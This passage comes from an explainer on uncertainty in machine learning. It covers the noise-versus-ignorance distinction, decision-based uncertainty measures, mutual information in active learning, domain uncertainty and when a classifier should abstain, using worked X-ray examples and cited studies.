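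The line is even less clear for chatbots, because they can ask questions. Suppose someone asks for the population of Georgia, and half of the people who ask this mean the country and half the US state. Given only that question, the chatbot has a 50% chance of choosing the right one, but one follow-up question would settle it. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* that this uncertainty can be called noise, given the conversation so far, or ignorance, given what the chatbot could still ask. They cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded in 2009 that the labels only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

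### What counts as more data?

Researchers often define ignorance as the uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that whether more data removes it depends on where the data come from. Suppose a hospital has two X-ray machines. Labels for scans from the old machine are coin flips. All scans from the new machine have the same label, but nobody knows whether it is "cast" or "no cast". If all the training data come from the old machine, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the label of a scan from the new one, however many training scans there are. A single labelled scan from the new machine removes that uncertainty.

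The standard measure, mutual information, counts the whole bit as ignorance, but the bit does not fit the definition of ignorance as uncertainty that disappears with more training data. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition, and proposes dividing ignorance into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that requires data from elsewhere. In practice, the boundary between the two parts is gradual. If on average one training scan in 1,000 comes from the new machine, a training set of 1,000 scans has a 37% chance of containing none.

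An observation can even turn noise into ignorance. In an example adapted from Young, a label is a coin flip, unrelated to the position of a hidden switch. Learning the position would not help predict the label, so the 1 bit of uncertainty is all noise. Now a sensor shows whether the label and the switch match. The label is still 50–50, but anyone who learned the switch's position could now work out the label. Total uncertainty stays at 1 bit, but all of it has changed from noise to ignorance.

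### Definitions that disagree

Kirchhof and colleagues collected the definitions in use and found that some contradict each other. Four of them concern ignorance:

- the number of models that still fit the data
- how much those models disagree about the label
- how far the input lies from the training data
- whatever remains of total uncertainty after subtracting noise

These definitions give different results for the case that Wimmer and colleagues used to criticize mutual information, in which a learner thinks a patient's chance of needing a cast is either 0 or 1. Ignorance is at its maximum if it means disagreement, and close to zero if it means the number of models. If it means distance from the training data, the example doesn't include enough information to determine it.

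Definitions of noise conflict too. One definition is the error that the best model of a chosen type would still make with unlimited data. Another is the spread of the labels at each input, regardless of the model. Suppose children and old people with a certain injury always need a cast and middle-aged people never do. A logistic regression on age can only fit log-odds that change linearly with age. Even with unlimited data, it will predict 50% for everyone if half of these people need a cast and their ages are distributed symmetrically around middle age. The noise is then 1 bit under the first definition and zero under the second.

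Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) demonstrated this conflict in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, using an artificial two-class problem with known probabilities and a curved class boundary. With 20,000 training examples, neural networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities justified. More data would not have reduced this excess, so someone might have taken it for noise, but wider networks removed it. With only 200 examples, a network of intermediate width came closest to the true probabilities. The widest networks became overconfident, so lower uncertainty did not necessarily mean less ignorance.

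Measuring noise by f*(x), as Ahdritz and colleagues do, settles this dispute. The logistic regression's 1 bit is then ignorance, because a different model with the same inputs could remove it. Anyone using this measure still has to state which inputs they chose.

### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two words cannot cover everything researchers want to measure. They name four quantities that the literature mixes up: a model's uncertainty, how far new data would reduce it, how well the model predicts, and how much the data vary. Their alternative begins with a decision. Let ℓ(a, z) be the loss from action a if the unknown outcome is z. The uncertainty of a belief p is the expected loss of the best available action, judged by that belief:

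h(p) = min over a of E_p[ℓ(a, z)].

Familiar measures of uncertainty are special cases of h. It is the variance when the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy when the action is to report probabilities and the loss is the log loss.

Other decisions need other measures of uncertainty. Suppose a doctor assigns a loss of 1 to a needless cast and a loss of 4 to a missing one. At a 90% chance that the patient needs a cast, putting one on is best, with an expected loss of 0.1. At a 10% chance, leaving it off is best, with an expected loss of 0.4. The two predictions have the same entropy, but the expected loss is four times as high for the second.

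Reducibility is then the expected fall in h after some specified new data:

expected reduction = h(p now) − E[h(p after the new data)].

For a patient with a 50% chance of a fracture, the best action is a cast, with an expected loss of 0.5. If a side view would move the chance to 90% or 10%, the expected loss afterwards is the average of 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.25. The side view therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.25, while an identical copy of the front view would not reduce it at all. The doctor can compare these reductions with the price of an X-ray without deciding whether the original 50% was noise or ignorance.

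Defining the reduction in uncertainty requires specifying the loss, the learning method and how the data are collected. With unlimited new data, the reduction splits uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts, but Bickford Smith and colleagues advise against putting much weight on that split because nobody has unlimited data. Estimating the reduction from a limited amount of new data is more useful. However, the true source of the data is unknown, so the model usually has to simulate the new data itself, and a poor model will simulate them poorly. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore insist on checking models against outside evidence as well.

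### Why mutual information can still guide data collection

Bickford Smith and colleagues treat mutual information as an estimate, often a bad one, of how far a model's entropy will fall in the long run. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is unknown and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the first toss has an entropy of 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. After many tosses, the entropy will not have fallen if the coin is fair, but it will have fallen by about 0.53 bits if the coin lands heads 90% of the time, and by about 1 bit if it has two heads. The estimate is right on average over all the possible coins but may be far off for a particular one.

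Yet mutual information works well in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next. In the experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues report, choosing examples by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing them by total entropy, even though total entropy tended to be the better estimate of the long-run fall.

They explain this by pointing out that active learning proceeds in small steps. In simple models where they could calculate everything exactly, mutual information was closer to the information the next observation would give about the model's parameters than to the long-run fall in entropy. They do not claim that this always holds. Total entropy also has a defect for active learning, because it stays high for an ambiguous scan however many similar scans people have labelled. A program that chooses scans by total entropy may keep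 requesting labels that are no better than random guesses.

Learning about the parameters is still only a substitute for learning about the predictions that matter. Young gives a formula for the value of an observation that subtracts any information it would duplicate, and shows that an observation can be very informative about a model but useless for the prediction in question.

### Are two categories too many, enough or too few?

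Sale and colleagues defended the distinction between noise and ignorance in 2026. They argue, according to Alamri and colleagues, that "reducible" always means reducible within a stated setup, which specifies whether the data, the features or the type of model may change. The same uncertainty can therefore be noise in one setup and ignorance in another without contradiction. On this view, the critics have found faults in particular formulas, not in the distinction itself.

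This is closer to Bickford Smith and colleagues' position than it sounds, since both sides require a list of what may change before anyone calls an uncertainty reducible. Alamri and colleagues accept the two terms on that condition. Kirchhof and colleagues would also keep the terms, as long as authors say exactly what they mean by them. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the old names help or mislead. On either view, it is hard to defend reporting an "epistemic uncertainty" without specifying any setup.

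Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, want a third category. They call it domain uncertainty, and it concerns whether an input resembles the training data at all. They propose to model inputs and labels together:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

The factor p(y | x) contains both noise and ignorance about the label, while p(x) is low for unfamiliar inputs. The reason for separating these factors is that uncertainty about a label is bounded. With two classes it cannot exceed 1 bit, so a blurred wrist scan and a photograph of a bicycle may receive the same label uncertainty.

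To test this, they trained an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10 and mixed its test images with photographs of house numbers, which made up 20% of the total and fit none of the ten classes. The house numbers did not have systematically higher ignorance estimates than the ordinary images. They then discarded the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. Ranking by estimated ignorance did worst, estimated noise and the network's plain confidence did better, and multiplying by the true p(x) did best.

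The true p(x) is known only in such an experiment, so the last result shows only what a perfect estimate might achieve. Aldomà and colleagues concede that modelling images well enough is very difficult, and they cite earlier work in which generative models gave unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. They also concede that a single joint score does not show whether its value comes from noise, ignorance or an unusual input. An input can also be rare but easy to label, like a clear scan of an unusual fracture. Domain uncertainty is therefore better understood as a warning that the other estimates may be unreliable than as a third part of the uncertainty about the label.

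### Deciding whether to answer

Many decisions need none of these distinctions. Suppose a classifier may abstain at a fixed cost of 0.2, while a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one nothing. If it is calibrated and its confidence is s, answering costs 1 − s on average. It should answer only if

1 − s < 0.2, that is, if s > 0.8.

In cases A and B of the X-ray example, the prediction is always 50%. Answering would give an average loss of 0.5 per scan, so the classifier should abstain in both cases, even though every f*(x) is 0.5 in case A and either 0 or 1 in case B. This follows from the guarantee that calibration gives for any decision based only on the prediction.

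The measure of total uncertainty has to fit the loss. With three classes, the prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an entropy of 1 bit and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has 1.37 bits. But the second is wrong 40% of the time and the first 50%, so a program that abstained when entropy was highest would discard the more accurate one. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, conclude from theory and experiments that the uncertainty measure should match the loss used to judge the answers. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), an earlier version of that work, reports that with a random forest on forest-cover data, rejecting cases by total uncertainty worked better than rejecting them by estimated noise or estimated ignorance alone.

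*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) describes a once common rule for abstaining, which rejects any input whose ignorance score exceeds a threshold and answers all the others, however unsure the classifier is about the class. The paper replaces this rule with an extra class, "none of these", whose score competes with those of the ordinary classes. The table shows error rates on ImageNet and related collections when the ignorance score is the distance to the nearest known images. For unfamiliar objects, only abstaining counts as correct.

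| Test images | Ignorance score alone | Combined with class scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 27.4% | 27.1% |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Unfamiliar objects similar to ImageNet's (NINCO) | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| Unfamiliar plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 58.5% | 51.1% |

Combining the scores helped mainly with unfamiliar objects and slightly hurt performance on corrupted images. An ignorance score can improve on the 80% rule here only because distribution shift breaks the calibration the rule depends on.

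Hofman and colleagues found that mutual information was the best measure for detecting unfamiliar images, but the earlier version of their study shows that they compared it only with other measures of ignorance. The finding seems to contradict Aldomà and colleagues, but it does not show that ignorance detects such images better than noise or total uncertainty. The experiment with house numbers also penalized mistakes on ordinary images, and many of those mistakes come from ambiguity.

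### Deciding whether to pay for less uncertainty

The reason for a 50% prediction matters once someone can do something about it. Hofman and colleagues define ignorance as the expected fall in loss from learning f*(x) before predicting. This gives different values for the three X-ray cases, where C has an f*(x) of 0.7 for half of the scans and 0.3 for the rest:

| Case | Must answer: cost now | Must answer: cost knowing f*(x) | May abstain: cost now | May abstain: cost knowing f*(x) |
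|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Learning f*(x) would not reduce the loss in case A. In case B, it would remove every error and reduce the loss by 0.5 per scan, or by 0.2 if the classifier was abstaining. Over 1,000 scans with abstention allowed, a perfect model would therefore reduce the total loss by up to 200 in case B and by nothing in case A, even though the classifier's predictions, calibration and total uncertainty are the same in both. In case C, the model is ignorant of f*(x), but learning it would not change any decision, because the error rate would still be 30%, which is too high to justify answering when the loss from abstaining is 0.2.

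These values are upper limits on what more training data or a better model could achieve with the same scans. A particular plan may achieve much less, as when the hospital keeps collecting scans from its old machine. Errors in the split can also mislead the developer. Jiménez and colleagues found that bias was counted as noise, which makes a model that could be improved look as though it had reached its limit.

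Whether to consult an expert depends on how often the expert is wrong about these cases. Suppose an error adds a loss of 1 and a consultation adds 0.2. In case B, an expert who reads every scan correctly brings the expected loss to 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the classifier alone. In case A, an expert who sees only the same scan is wrong half the time, so the expected loss rises to 0.7. But an expert who can order the side view might be wrong only 10% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.3. High noise is therefore a reason not to consult someone with the same information, but it may be a good reason to consult someone with more. The simple 80% rule also fails when "abstain" means "ask the expert", because the expected loss from abstaining then varies from case to case.

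### Choosing what to label

Estimated ignorance has its best record in active learning. Mutual information has an advantage over total entropy there, and Hofman and colleagues found that a measure of ignorance based on the error rate consistently did better than the other measures they tested. This measure is the expected fall in the error rate from learning f*(x), averaged over the ensemble's members as if each were right in turn. If two members give "cast" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the measure is zero because both favour "cast". If they give 0.4 and 0.9, the average is 0.65 and the choice is again "cast". Switching to "no cast" would cut the error rate from 0.6 to 0.4 if the first member is right, but there is nothing to gain from switching if the second is right, so the measure is 0.1. Using it to choose what to label favours inputs where learning f*(x) might change the answer.

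Relative values are enough for this task, as they were with evidential networks. The size of the estimate matters when a developer is deciding whether to buy another 10,000 labels at all. The developer can estimate the benefit by training on growing portions of the existing data and measuring how quickly the test loss falls. If the loss has stopped falling, more of the same data will probably not help that model, but a different model, another source of scans or a second view still might.
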